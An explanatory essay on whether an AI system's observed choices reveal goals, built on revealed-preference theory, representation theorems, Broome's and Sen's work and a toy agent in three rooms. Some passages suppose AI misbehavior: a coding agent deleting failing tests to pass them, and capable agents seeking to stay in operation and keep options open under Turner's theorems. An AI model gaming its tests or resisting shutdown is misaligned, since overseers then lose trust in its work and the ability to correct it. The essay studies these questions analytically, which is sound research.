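# Whether Observed Behavior Can Reveal If an AI System Is Goal-Directed

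## What it means to read a goal off behavior

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is goal-directed if it acts to bring about certain outcomes and adjusts when circumstances change which actions would do so. The most readily available evidence is a record of what the system did. Economists have worked on a version of the problem of inferring goals from behavior since the 1930s, asking what a shopper's purchases show about the shopper's preferences, and philosophers have asked what a person's choices show about beliefs and desires. Much of the theory that now bears on AI comes from these two fields.

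The answer matters because developers watch a system in some situations and then release it into others. Suppose a coding agent edits a program until every automated test passes. It may be working toward a program that does its job, or only toward passing the tests, or it may be repeating edits that resemble successful ones from its training. If the tests are thorough, the log looks the same in each case. But if the agent can delete failing tests, an agent working only toward passing the tests has a reason to do so. The worry about unintended goals is largely that training may produce a system whose aim agrees with the intended one in every observed case but departs from it later.

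### An agent in three rooms

A small example shows most of the difficulties. Three rooms, X, Y and Z, form a ring. The doors open one way, from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z back to X. Going through a door costs 1 coin, and staying put is free. An agent starts in X with 10 coins. It moves to Y, then to Z, then back to X, where the record ends with the agent holding 7 coins.

A *menu* is the set of options available at a choice, and here every menu has two, stay or move on. An *outcome* is the state of affairs a choice leads to, described without the route, such as being in X with 7 coins. A *history* is the full sequence of situations, observations and actions, in this case the walk through Y and Z with a coin gone at each door. An agent that stayed in X and lost 3 coins through a hole in its pocket would reach the same outcome by a different history. A *policy* is a rule for what a system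 does in every situation it could meet. The record doesn't determine the policy here, because the walk fits both "always move on" and "move on until 7 coins remain, then stop".

### Preference, utility and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. A ranking is complete if it covers every pair of options, and transitive if A ranks above C whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C. A *utility function* assigns numbers to the options so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a plain ranking, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 500, 2, −7 describe the same preferences over three options.

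A utility function doesn't have to track anything an onlooker would call a benefit. If an agent wants as few coins as possible, its utility function can be minus the number of coins, and the walk raises its utility from −10 to −7. Another agent might value each coin at 1 and a completed tour of the ring at 5. For that agent, staying in X is worth 10 and touring is worth 7 + 5 = 12. It has a *process preference*, which is a preference that depends on how a result comes about, because it would value being in X with 7 coins less if it hadn't made the tour.

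When an agent is unsure what its action will lead to, the sizes of its utilities start to matter. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* uses the example of deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. The boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. Living on it has utility 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it leaks, while staying at home has utility 100 either way. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability, so the boat scores 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than the 100 for staying at home. Expected utility theory requires agents to choose the act with the highest expected utility, or to act as if they did. The "as if" wording has caused a great deal of trouble. The theory doesn't limit what agents can assign utilities to.

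### Samuelson's proposal

Nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure, which nobody could measure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that utility, once discredited as a psychological concept, could explain human behavior only in a circular sense, and that even the most modern analysis of his day still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He suggested starting from choices instead. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) gives the central definition: a consumer who takes bundle x when bundle y was also available reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson added one condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion.

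Scholars dispute how radical Samuelson meant to be. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that from about the middle of 1938 he advocated ordinal utility, which only ranks options. Moscati calls the usual image of the young Samuelson, as someone replacing mental states with behavior altogether, misleading. A decade after the first paper, Samuelson wrote of an "individual guinea-pig" who reveals his preference pattern by his market behavior, "if there is such a consistent pattern". Choices can reveal a pattern only if one exists, and whether one exists depends on how the observer describes the options.

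Whether the agent's choices among the three rooms are consistent depends on how the options are described. If the options are the rooms alone, the agent has revealed a preference for Y over X, for Z over Y, and for X over Z. These choices satisfy the weak axiom, because no pair appears reversed, but they violate the strong axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950 to rule out cycles of any length. If the options are rooms together with coins, the agent chose Y with 9 coins over X with 10, then Z with 8 over Y with 9, then X with 7 over Z with 8. These choices violate neither axiom, and together they rank X with 7 coins above X with 10. They form a cycle only if the observer assumes that the agent would rather have 10 coins than 7 in the same room, which is reasonable but not shown by any choice in the record.

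Thoma describes the maneuver in general form. A preference cycle in which b beats a, c beats b and a beats c disappears if the two occurrences of a count as different outcomes. If observers may always split outcomes this way, the axioms rule out very little, and over complete histories they rule out nothing, since every policy maximizes some utility function there. Thoma reports a remedy from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that rationality requires indifference between certain outcomes even when a model lists them separately. This would restore the cycle, but it requires a judgment about which differences are worth caring about, which observers cannot get from the choices themselves.

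### What a representation theorem asserts

A *representation theorem* proves that choices obey certain axioms exactly when they can be described as maximizing something. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state one of the simplest in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. Suppose a chooser picks exactly one option from every possible menu drawn from a finite set. There is a single ranking under which each pick is the highest-ranked option on its menu if and only if the picks meet one condition: when the chooser picks an option from a menu, they also pick it from every smaller menu drawn from that one that still includes it.

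In the proof, a ranks above b whenever the chooser picks a from the pair. This ranking cannot run in a circle, with a over b, b over c and c over a. The chooser must pick something from the menu of all three. If it picks a, then by the condition it also picks a from the pair of a and c, which contradicts c over a. Picking b or c leads to the same kind of contradiction. The condition also implies that the option picked from any menu is the one that beats each of the others in a pair. The proof does not depend on how the chooser arrived at its picks.

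Other theorems have the same form. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, compare two famous ones, Richter's for abstract menus and Afriat's for shoppers with budgets. They describe the theorems' common aim as finding conditions under which an observer may view somebody "as if" maximizing a preference or a utility function. They also point out that an agent that is indifferent between all options maximizes its utility whatever it does, so if an observer sees only one pick from each menu and may attribute indifference freely, any record of choices is consistent with maximization. Afriat's theorem avoids this problem by requiring a utility function on which more goods are always better. In the three rooms, the assumption that "10 coins are better than 7" also rules out universal indifference.

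The best-known theorems concern choice under uncertainty. If an agent's preferences satisfy a list of constraints, there is a probability function and a utility function, unique apart from the choice of scale and zero point, whose expected utilities rank the options just as the agent does. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) argues that the theorems do not show that these functions are the agent's beliefs and desires. A cash machine, for example, can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it is not one. In another example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. The theorem still yields Holmes's old probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe anything in his mind. One may object that such a case is psychologically impossible,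 but Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on an extra claim about how minds connect to action, which is not part of the theorem.

Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, stacked alphabetically, and chooses A. An observer concludes that the chooser thinks A is the better candidate, but the chooser never opened the files and simply takes whichever is on top. They also imagine a person who has a clear inner measure of happiness but, through some fault, acts to minimize it. That person's choices perfectly fit a ranking that is the exact opposite of what the person wants.

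Not everyone regards this gap as a problem. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that philosophers typically take utilities to be psychologically real, whereas economists typically take them to be mere representations of an agent's preferences. On the economists' reading, the theorem leaves nothing out. That position is harder to hold when predicting what an AI system will do next year. The functions summarize choices from the menus the theorem covers, and how far the summary extends to new kinds of situation depends on what produced the choices.

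### Coherence and goals

Choices are *coherent* when they fit together as if a single ranking or utility function lay behind them. Coherence is easy to achieve. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option satisfies Rubinstein and Salant's condition on every menu and has a utility function. But its picks change if the options are renamed without changing what they lead to, so it would be odd to say it pursues outcomes.

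Goal-directedness adds a particular sensitivity to circumstances. Suppose three identical houses each have a different device running the heating. A thermostat switches the boiler on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A lookup table switches it at fixed clock times, copied from the thermostat's switching over a typical winter week. A planner uses a model of how the house gains and loses heat to predict the temperature each possible setting would produce, then picks the setting that comes nearest to 20. Over an ordinary week, all three may switch the boiler at the same times, to the minute.

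Then someone leaves a window open at noon. The thermostat and the planner run the boiler longer, and the lookup table carries on as before. Next, an electrician crosses the wires, so that the "on" signal turns the boiler off. The thermostat keeps sending "on" as the house gets colder. If the planner can correct its model from the readings, it works out the new connection and sends "off". By the definition at the start of this section, the planner is directed at warmth and the lookup table is not. The thermostat is somewhere in between, since it adjusts to the open window but not to the crossed wires. Goal-directedness on this definition is a matter of degree, and it is always relative to some range of changes in circumstance.

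The definition leaves consciousness aside. Some philosophers hold that preferences are states of mind that people and perhaps higher animals have and machines lack. Others, called functionalists, identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behavior. On one such view, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences are real to the extent that the best theories of human, animal or machine behavior need them. The planner's target of 20 degrees counts as a preference on that view, because we can't explain why the planner reversed its signal without it.

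### Four readings of one walk

There are at least four ways to understand the agent that walked round the ring.

- It was exploited. It prefers each next room to the last by more than a coin, and it also likes having coins, so it has paid 3 of them to end up where it started. The standard example is a stamp collector with circular preferences over three stamps who pays 10 cents for every swap. After six swaps she holds her original stamp and is 60 cents poorer.
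- It values the tour, and got what it paid for.
- It wants to be rid of its coins, and the doors are a way to spend them.
- It moves at random. If it tosses a fair coin at each step to decide between staying and moving, it completes this exact walk one time in eight.

Watching for longer rules out some explanations. An agent with circular preferences keeps paying until its money runs out, so after ten moves it is in Y with no coins. An agent that wants to get rid of its coins ends up the same way. An agent that values completed tours, and can count, makes three tours and stops in X with one coin left. The random mover soon pauses somewhere. To distinguish the first two agents, an experimenter has to change the situation.

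| Reading | Moving becomes free | A bin in X accepts coins | A locked door bars the way from Y to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited | Moves on | Ignores the bin and pays to enter Y | Pays to enter Y |
| Values the tour | Goes round | Ignores the bin and goes round | Stays in X |
| Wants to be rid of coins | Has no reason to move | Throws its coins away | Pays to enter Y |
| Random | Moves about half the time | Uses the bin as often as any other option | Moves about half the time |

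Each column depends on an assumption that no one has observed to be true. The locked door is informative only if the agent knows about it, because an agent that loves tours but doesn't know the door is locked will pay to enter Y like the others. Free movement is evidence against a wish to get rid of coins only if the agent's preferences haven't changed since yesterday. The bin is a fair test only if its presence doesn't change how the agent regards the doors, and Amartya Sen's objections to revealed preference rely on cases where adding an option changes how a person regards the existing ones. If any one of these assumptions is dropped, the results again fit several readings.

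Econometricians call this problem *identification*, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. When identification fails, more data of the same kind does not help. A million repetitions of the original walk would rule out the random mover but not the other three readings. For AI systems, the question is which further observations, combined with which assumptions, would separate the explanations that still fit.

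Some explanations are harder to tell apart than these. A device that has no preferences and follows the rule "take the next door" does what the exploited agent does in all three of the changed situations. Raising the fee might distinguish them, since an agent that merely prefers Y to X should refuse to pay at some price. But a longer rule with a price limit would produce a refusal at the same price, and for any finite list of tests someone could write a table that gives the exploited agent's answer to each. Elliott, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, similarly concludes that people's choices radically underdetermine their beliefs and desires, despite what the theorems seem to show. The agent and the table differ in what produces their choices and in what they would do in a situation not on the list.

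## Why any behavior fits some preference over histories

Suppose an observer knew the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that will never arise. The observer could then distinguish the agent from a lookup table that matches it only on a finite list of tests. But the observer still couldn't tell what the agent prefers if its preferences may concern histories, because any deterministic policy (one that takes a single definite action after each history) maximizes some utility function over histories. Anyone who has the policy can write that function down.

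### From a policy to a utility function

Let h stand for the history so far, a for an action the agent could take next, and π(h) for the action its policy actually takes after h. Define a utility function as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum of these numbers over all its steps. If the run lasts T steps, following π gives a total of T, the maximum, because no step is worth more than 1. A policy that departs from π after some history it actually reaches gets 0 at that step, so its total is at most T − 1. Following π gives 1 at every step whatever the world does, so π has the highest expected utility whatever probabilities the agent assigns to events. If the run never ends, a discount keeps the sum finite. With each step weighted at 0.9 of the one before, following π gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and every departure lowers the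 total.

The sum must be changed when the agent's own actions affect how long the run lasts. For example, suppose a device presses its off switch at the first step of a run that would otherwise last ten steps, and its policy, if it somehow failed to press, would be to sit still from then on. Pressing earns 1 and ends the run. Not pressing earns 0 at the first step and then 1 for each of nine steps of sitting still, so the device's actual behavior scores 1 when the alternative scores 9. Giving 0 at every step after the first departure from the policy fixes this, because pressing still earns 1 and not pressing now earns 0.

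Randomized policies are harder to single out with a utility function. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to stay or move. Its expected utility is the average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies the coin might produce, so it can be optimal only if each of those policies is also optimal. A constant utility function, which assigns 1 to every action after every history, makes the coin-tossing policy optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too. If the observer counts the result of the toss as part of the history, the policy becomes "move after heads, stay after tails", which is deterministic, so the construction applies to it.

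### Three utility functions for one walk

"Always move on" and "move on until 7 coins remain, then stop" both fit the recorded walk, and the construction gives a different utility function for each. The table shows how much utility three policies would get over six steps, starting in X with 10 coins, under each of these functions and under a constant one.

| Policy | Function built from "always move on" | Function built from "stop at 7 coins" | Constant function |
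|---|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Move on until 7 coins remain, then stop | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Both functions were constructed to fit the three recorded steps after those steps were observed, but they predict different fourth steps. The observer can't tell which one belongs to the agent without already knowing whether the agent leaves X again, which is what the utility function was meant to predict.

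The construction also works for machines that few people would credit with preferences. If a random number generator controls a robot's motors, the robot twitches. Once the generator's outputs are known, the robot's movements can be shown to maximize a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch it actually made. If the robot breaks down after forty minutes, the function can also assign 1 to breaking down at that moment. A machine built to twitch as many times as possible would be different, because it would have a reason to guard its power supply and collect spare parts. Both machines maximize a utility function, but only the second adjusts its actions to bring about an outcome.

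This weakens an argument that was once common in discussions of AI risk. In that argument, a system much more capable than the people watching it could notice and remove any inconsistency they could exploit. It would therefore look to them like a maximizer of expected utility, and such maximizers are dangerous. The last step is plausible if the utility function is a simple one about the state of the world, such as the number of coins in a vault. But the twitching robot also maximizes a utility function, and that does not make it dangerous.

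The theorem usually cited in this argument, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences among lotteries, which are gambles that give each outcome a probability. It is useful in practice because it lets an observer describe preferences compactly. Writing down someone's preferences among 1,000 outcomes pair by pair would take 499,500 entries, but if the preferences are transitive and complete, a ranked list of 1,000 is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, yet 1,000 numbers can still describe all the preferences among them if those preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms. When the outcomes are complete histories, this advantage disappears. With free doors and two options at each step, the ring has 2²⁰ possible sequences of twenty actions, a little over a million, and a utility function over histories may give each its own number. Writing down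 the function then takes as much space as writing down the policy. If nothing in the world is left to chance, most of the axioms also have no effect, and little is required except that the ranking be complete and transitive.

### Counting only the room

Now suppose utility depends only on the room the agent is in. Moving carries no penalty, and the agent can always stay where it is. If it looks one step ahead, leaving X for Y is strictly best only if Y is worth more than X. Likewise, Z must be worth more than Y, and X must be worth more than Z. X would then have to be worth more than itself, so no utility function over rooms makes all three moves strictly best.

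Planning further ahead doesn't make the walk strictly best either. A farsighted agent may pass through a poor room to reach a good one. If X, Y and Z are worth 1, 0 and 5 per step, an agent with enough steps left goes through Y and settles in Z, which it then has no reason to leave. Whatever the values are, an agent in the highest-valued room gets the highest value at every remaining step by staying there. Leaving can at best equal this, if another room is tied for highest. A full tour leaves every room, including the best one, so three moves are enough to show that no utility function of this kind makes the walk strictly best.

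Ties are still possible. If all three rooms are worth the same to the agent, walking between them is as good as any other behavior. Bringing back the fee rules out this explanation if the agent values coins even slightly, because leaving the best room then costs coins and gains nothing. This condition is the familiar assumption that 10 coins are better than 7.

The agent's three moves became evidence against a utility function only because the observer decided that actions, order and the past should not count, and nothing in the record supports that decision. Testing whether the agent does the same thing at Y after arriving by different routes would not support it either. An agent that always moves on would pass this test because it ignores the past, but no utility function over rooms alone can single it out. To do that, utility has to depend on the current action, with 1 for going through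 a door and 0 for staying. Behavior that ignores history can therefore come from a process preference.

The boundary between outcomes and histories is also less firm than the definitions suggest. When each door costs a coin, the number of coins left is 10 minus the number of doors the agent has passed through. If an observer defines an outcome as a room together with a number of coins, the outcome includes a count of the agent's moves, and a utility function that rises as the coins run out makes the walk strictly best. In larger worlds, computer logs, footprints and memories are likewise part of the present state and record how it came about.

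A utility function over snapshots that leave out all such traces cannot express some preferences people have. People care whether a candidate won an election fairly as well as who holds office afterwards, and a programmer may care whether the tests pass because the program works or because somebody deleted the failing ones. An observer who adopts such a function can make claims that behavior could refute, but may be wrong about what kind of preferences the system has. Separately, even with a fixed set of states, behavior is usually consistent with several reward functions.

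### Broome's traveler

Philosophers reached the same difficulty by thinking about human rationality. David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome distinguishes two kinds of Humean. Extreme Humeans hold only that no preference is irrational. Moderate Humeans add that a person cannot rationally hold certain preferences together, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They also hold that if A leads to a result someone likes better than the result of B, it is irrational for that person to prefer B, unless the person has an intrinsic preference between A and B. This exception covers process preferences. An agent that loves tours has an intrinsic preference for going through doors, so its walk does not violate the rule.

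*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) examines at length Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He chooses Rome over mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, but his explanation makes sense.

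The usual way to save transitivity is to describe the options more finely. Staying at home is cowardly for Maurice when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If these count as two separate outcomes, his preferences no longer form a cycle. He ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home with cowardice.

But this move works for every circle of preferences, sensible or not. Filipović's example is Herb, an investor whose only aim is a good return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each company when comparing it with another. Splitting "Fiat" in two makes Herb's preferences transitive, just as splitting an option did for Maurice. If any split is allowed, transitivity rules out no preferences. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either allow every split,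 which leaves them with the extreme view in practice, or rule some out, which means calling certain preferences irrational in themselves.

James Dreier concludes in *Rational preference* (1996) that nobody can reveal intransitive preferences through behavior. The option a person turned down on Monday and the one they took on Tuesday differ at least in their date, and perhaps in other ways that matter to the person. Amartya Sen uses a similar case, about a guest choosing fruit, to question whether choices by themselves can be inconsistent.

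### Which differences may matter

Broome's remedy is to let rationality determine which differences between outcomes can matter. It takes two forms, which he regards as equivalent. One is the requirement of indifference that Thoma reports, and the other treats outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his view, such a preference is rational because the outcomes differ in how good they are. If it really is cowardly to refuse the mountain, then staying at home after refusing it is worse than staying at home after refusing Rome, and Maurice's preferences are not irrational.

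Filipović objects that this test is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice picks the mountain over home for a different reason. At home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he'd feel silly watching it after turning down the real thing. To decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse, we have to decide whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two evenings as different, which is the question the test was meant to answer. If feeling silly is enough to make them different, it is hard to see why Herb's dislikes are not. If it isn't enough, Maurice may ask what he gains by ignoring something he cares about.

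To predict an AI system, an observer needs to know what it actually cares about. Broome's remedy is of limited use for this because it concerns what an agent may reasonably care about. Training might well produce a system that treats two outcomes as different for no good reason, such as the name of the folder where a file ends up. An observer who merged those outcomes because a reasonable agent would be indifferent between them could wrongly conclude that the system's preferences are circular when they are stable.

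Dreier offers moderate Humeans a test that does not rely on what is reasonable. If Maurice's finer ranking is genuine, he must also prefer staying home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never actually face a choice between these two, because staying home is free of cowardice only when mountaineering is not the alternative. But he can imagine the comparison and say which he prefers, and if he prefers mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive after all. Filipović accepts that people can know such preferences but points out that Herb may have all the ones he needs to pass the test too.

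In another defense of the moderate Humean, published in *Topoi* in 2020, Mamou argues that choosing how to describe the outcomes is a task for a theory separate from decision theory. Decision theory assumes that whoever set up the problem has already included everything relevant to the agent. Maurice's preferences are irrational if three outcomes include everything he cares about and rational if it takes four, and he cannot claim that both are true. On this view, moderate Humeans can still say that, given a description, consistency is the only constraint on preferences. Filipović goes on to criticize this defense.

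Filipović replies that it matters a great deal to Herb whether Fiat appears next to Renault or next to Volkswagen, so a description that included everything he cares about would have four outcomes, and Herb would pass. Mamou's defense seems to succeed against the charge that moderate Humeanism collapses, since a Humean need not supply the theory of descriptions. But it does not help someone who has only a record of choices and so lacks the independent account of what matters to the agent that the defense relies on. Asking an AI system directly does not obviously provide that account. Its answers are also actions, and the utility function built from its policy assigns them 1, as it does all its other actions. The answers are therefore evidence about its preferences only if there is some reason to think it reports them accurately.

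Connecting coarse descriptions of outcomes to finer ones does not remove the circle in Maurice's choices. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory connects them by making the desirability of a coarse option the average desirability of the finer ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maurice values home without cowardice at 10, Rome at 8, mountaineering at 5, and home with cowardice at 2. If he thought staying home was equally likely to be cowardly or not, "home" would be worth 6. But when the alternative is Rome, he knows staying home is not cowardly, so he chooses home (10) over Rome (8). When the alternative is mountaineering, he knows it is cowardly, so he chooses mountaineering (5) over home (2). He also chooses Rome (8) over mountaineering (5), which completes the circle.

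Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of life and not in others. For AI systems, this would mean stating which differences count for each kind of task, for example that only prices and goods count in buying and selling. This assumption would still come from outside the data, but it would be explicit.

### Simplicity and prediction

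The utility construction takes an agent's complete policy as its input, so it still works when an observer knows everything the agent would do. But an observer with the complete policy can also check whether the agent is goal-directed, by looking up what it does when someone locks a door or crosses the wires of a boiler. The agent's behavior as a whole is therefore informative, even though learning that it fits some utility function is not, because every agent fits one.

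One objection to the construction is that nobody could build most of the policies it covers. Language models read text as tokens, which are word-sized units. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table with one entry for every twenty-token text would need about 10⁹⁴ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any system that handles long histories must therefore use a much shorter procedure, such as one that steers toward outcomes.

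A preference for short explanations rules out the vast majority of conceivable policies, but it doesn't favor outcomes over rules. "Always move on" fits in a single line of code, and so does "twitch whenever the generator gives an odd number". A program that models the rooms, predicts where each door leads and compares the results is longer. In the ring, the preference for short explanations therefore counts against interpreting the agent as pursuing something.

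Ronny Fernandez's version of the reply avoids that weakness by defining a system as goal-directed if modeling it as an expected utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict what it does. The most efficient way may be the one that takes the least work. Someone playing against a chess program could work through its code by hand to find its next move, but it is easier to ask what move would help it win. Or the most efficient way may be the shortest program that makes the prediction. To predict the twitching robot, one could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole world and picks the action that best serves a utility function tailored to the robot's twitches would be longer and predict no better, so the robot doesn't count as goal-directed.

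Both senses of efficiency depend on something besides the system. People who know little about computers may find it easiest to predict a laptop by supposing that it wants things, but their ignorance is no reason to expect the laptop to seize resources. Brevity looks more objective, though it depends on the programming language, because changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount. That amount is negligible for a long and varied record, but for a record of three moves it can reverse the conclusion about whether the system is goal-directed.

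A list of switching times predicts the heating planner's behavior well enough until the record includes open windows and crossed wires. Then the list no longer predicts its behavior, and "it is trying to reach 20 degrees" becomes the short description that does. The proposal can therefore separate planners from twitching robots, which the utility construction cannot do. To do this, it adds a preference for efficient descriptions to the data, and it needs data in which the situation changes.

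### Training on checked results

Another reply is based on how developers train these systems rather than on the mathematics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, for instance by running tests on code, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If the program checks only results, training doesn't reward a preference for particular ways of reaching them, and it discourages that preference when it uses up time or money the task needed.

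Suppose developers train an agent in the ring. It starts in X with 10 coins, and after ten steps it scores 1 for being in Z plus 0.1 for each coin it still has. Going straight to Z leaves 8 coins and scores 1.8, while making a full tour first leaves 5 coins and scores 1.5. Training should therefore weaken any tendency to tour, even though some utility function over histories ranks touring best. This is a reason to doubt that systems trained on results will have history-based preferences for this kind of circling.

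Defenders of coherence arguments sometimes say they meant this all along, but the claims are clearer when kept separate. The theorems describe how an agent that cares about outcomes would choose if it chose well. The claim that a given system cares about outcomes is a prediction about what training produces, and it can be false even where the theorems hold.

The argument from training can fail in the ring. The rule "go through two doors, then stop" also scores 1.8 every time. An observer could expose the rule by starting the agent in Y, where it would overshoot Z and end up in X. If developers varied the starting room during training, the rule would lose points and something that tracks Z would score better. Varied tasks strengthen the case for concern with outcomes but do not complete it, because the rule "keep going until the walls look like Z's, then stop" scores perfectly from every starting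 room and may involve no more foresight than a thermostat has. Training also does not penalize touring the ring if going through doors loses no points. How much the argument from training supports depends on what the checks measured and how widely the tasks varied. A related argument, that agents who can be exploited come under pressure to become coherent, depends on what they lose by being exploited.

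### Keeping options open

Whether preferences are defined over outcomes or histories also affects one of the main predictions about capable AI systems, that most of them will try to stay in operation and keep their options open whatever their final goals. Alex Turner's theorems give conditions under which this holds for most utility functions over outcomes.

An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to room A, which has no exit. The right door leads to a hall with two buttons, one of which opens the way to room B and the other to room C. The agent cares only about which room it ends up in, and it ranks the three rooms without ties. Of the six possible rankings, two put A first, so the agent should go left, and four put B or C first, so it should go right. If all six are equally likely, an observer who knows only that the agent has a ranking and acts on it well should give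 a two-in-three chance that it goes right.

Suppose room A also has two buttons, which do nothing, and the agent's preferences concern histories of its actions and observations. The agent can go left or right and then press one of two buttons, so there are four histories. Pressing either button in A leaves the agent in A, but the two histories differ because the actions differ. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four histories, 12 have a history on the left at the top and 12 have one on the right, so the tendency to go right disappears.

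Turner's argument for the general case rests on relabeling. If we swap the names of the outcomes in any ranking of lotteries that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the new ranking also satisfies them, and its utility function is the old one with the same names swapped. So the share of relabeled preference rankings that favor keeping options open equals the share of relabeled utility functions that do. In environments where some actions leave more outcomes within reach, and for agents that give enough weight to the distant future, coherent preferences over outcomes are evidence that the agent will prefer to survive and keep its options open, but coherent preferences over action-observation histories are no evidence of this.

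The two-in-three figure depends on treating every relabeling as equally likely, but developers do not choose rewards that way. If they successfully train an agent to want room A, it goes left every time, no matter how many rooms are on the right.

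## Sen's case that choices alone cannot show consistency

In papers published between 1973 and 1997, the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can find fault with a set of choices without first knowing what the chooser cares about. In his view, two choices can be inconsistent only in relation to some aim, value or norm. If he is right, any test that judges an AI system's coherence from its answers alone relies on an assumption about what the system is after.

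Sen first criticized the inference from choice to preference. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) discusses the prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. A suspect who cares only about the length of their own sentence should confess, whatever the other does. Now suppose both stay silent because they follow a code against informing. An observer who equates preference with choice must conclude that each prefers a year in prison to going free. On Sen's reading, both would rather go free, but acting as if they had different preferences gives them a better result by their real ones, because each serves one year instead of five.

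An economist can answer that the suspects care about more than their prison sentences, and prefer prison with a clear conscience to freedom with a guilty one. Their silence fits that explanation and Sen's equally well. In later papers, Sen asked whether the choices even have to be consistent.

### The contraction condition and the weak axiom

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives an example of choices that seem irrational. A diner offered apple pie or brownies chooses the pie, but switches to the brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse.

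These choices violate the contraction condition, which Sen calls property α and which is also the condition in Rubinstein and Salant's theorem. It requires that an option picked from a large menu also be picked from any smaller menu that still contains it. The condition seems hard to dispute at first, because if the fastest runner in the world is Kenyan, she is also the fastest runner in Kenya.

Samuelson's weak axiom forbids picking x over y on one occasion and y over x on another. It applies to any two menus that share both options, whether or not one menu contains the other. When a person picks exactly one option from each menu, any choices that violate the contraction condition also violate the weak axiom, but the reverse is not true. Someone who picks x from {x, y, z} and y from {x, y, w} violates the weak axiom, but the contraction condition doesn't apply because neither menu contains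 the other. If that person also had to choose from {x, y}, either pick would violate the contraction condition, because it would conflict with the choice from one of the larger menus.

### A slice of cake, an apple and an invitation

A polite guest wants as much cake as she can get without taking the largest slice on the plate. Offered a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. She has picked medium from the three slices but not from the original two, which breaks the contraction condition. She has also picked small over medium and then medium over small, which breaks the weak axiom. If the host keeps adding larger slices, she moves up one size and breaks both conditions each time, even though anyone who knows her rule can predict every pick.

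In Sen's most famous case, a guest is offered a fruit basket with one apple in it, and out of courtesy she takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple, she would have taken the first. So she picks the first apple from {nothing, first apple, second apple} and nothing from {nothing, first apple}, which again breaks both conditions. If she took the second apple from the fuller basket instead, her choices would satisfy both conditions, although her manners and her reasons would be the same.

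The third case is an invitation to tea from someone the guest hardly knows. Given the choice between tea and going home, she stays for tea. When her host also offers cocaine, she goes home. She picks going home from the menu of three but not from the menu of two, so both conditions fail. She has learned something about her host from the extra option, and Sen speaks here of the "epistemic value" of a menu. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published a similar case in 1957, in which a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak. On learning that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs, the diner switches to steak, reasoning that only a good restaurant would serve them and that a good restaurant can cook a steak.

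Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) distinguish these cases in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. Nobody can state the norm against taking the last apple without referring to what else is in the basket. The guest's wish to avoid drug users doesn't refer to a menu, and the menu matters only as information about whether tea would satisfy that wish. The paper describes the apple case as one of menu-dependent criteria and the tea case as one of menu-dependent information.

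The agent in the three rooms could produce the same pattern. Suppose it moves from X to Y when it can only stay or move, but stays in X when the room also contains a bin that accepts coins, even though it never uses the bin. The agent may be erratic, or it may have taken the bin as a sign that somebody looks after room X, which would make X better than it had seemed.

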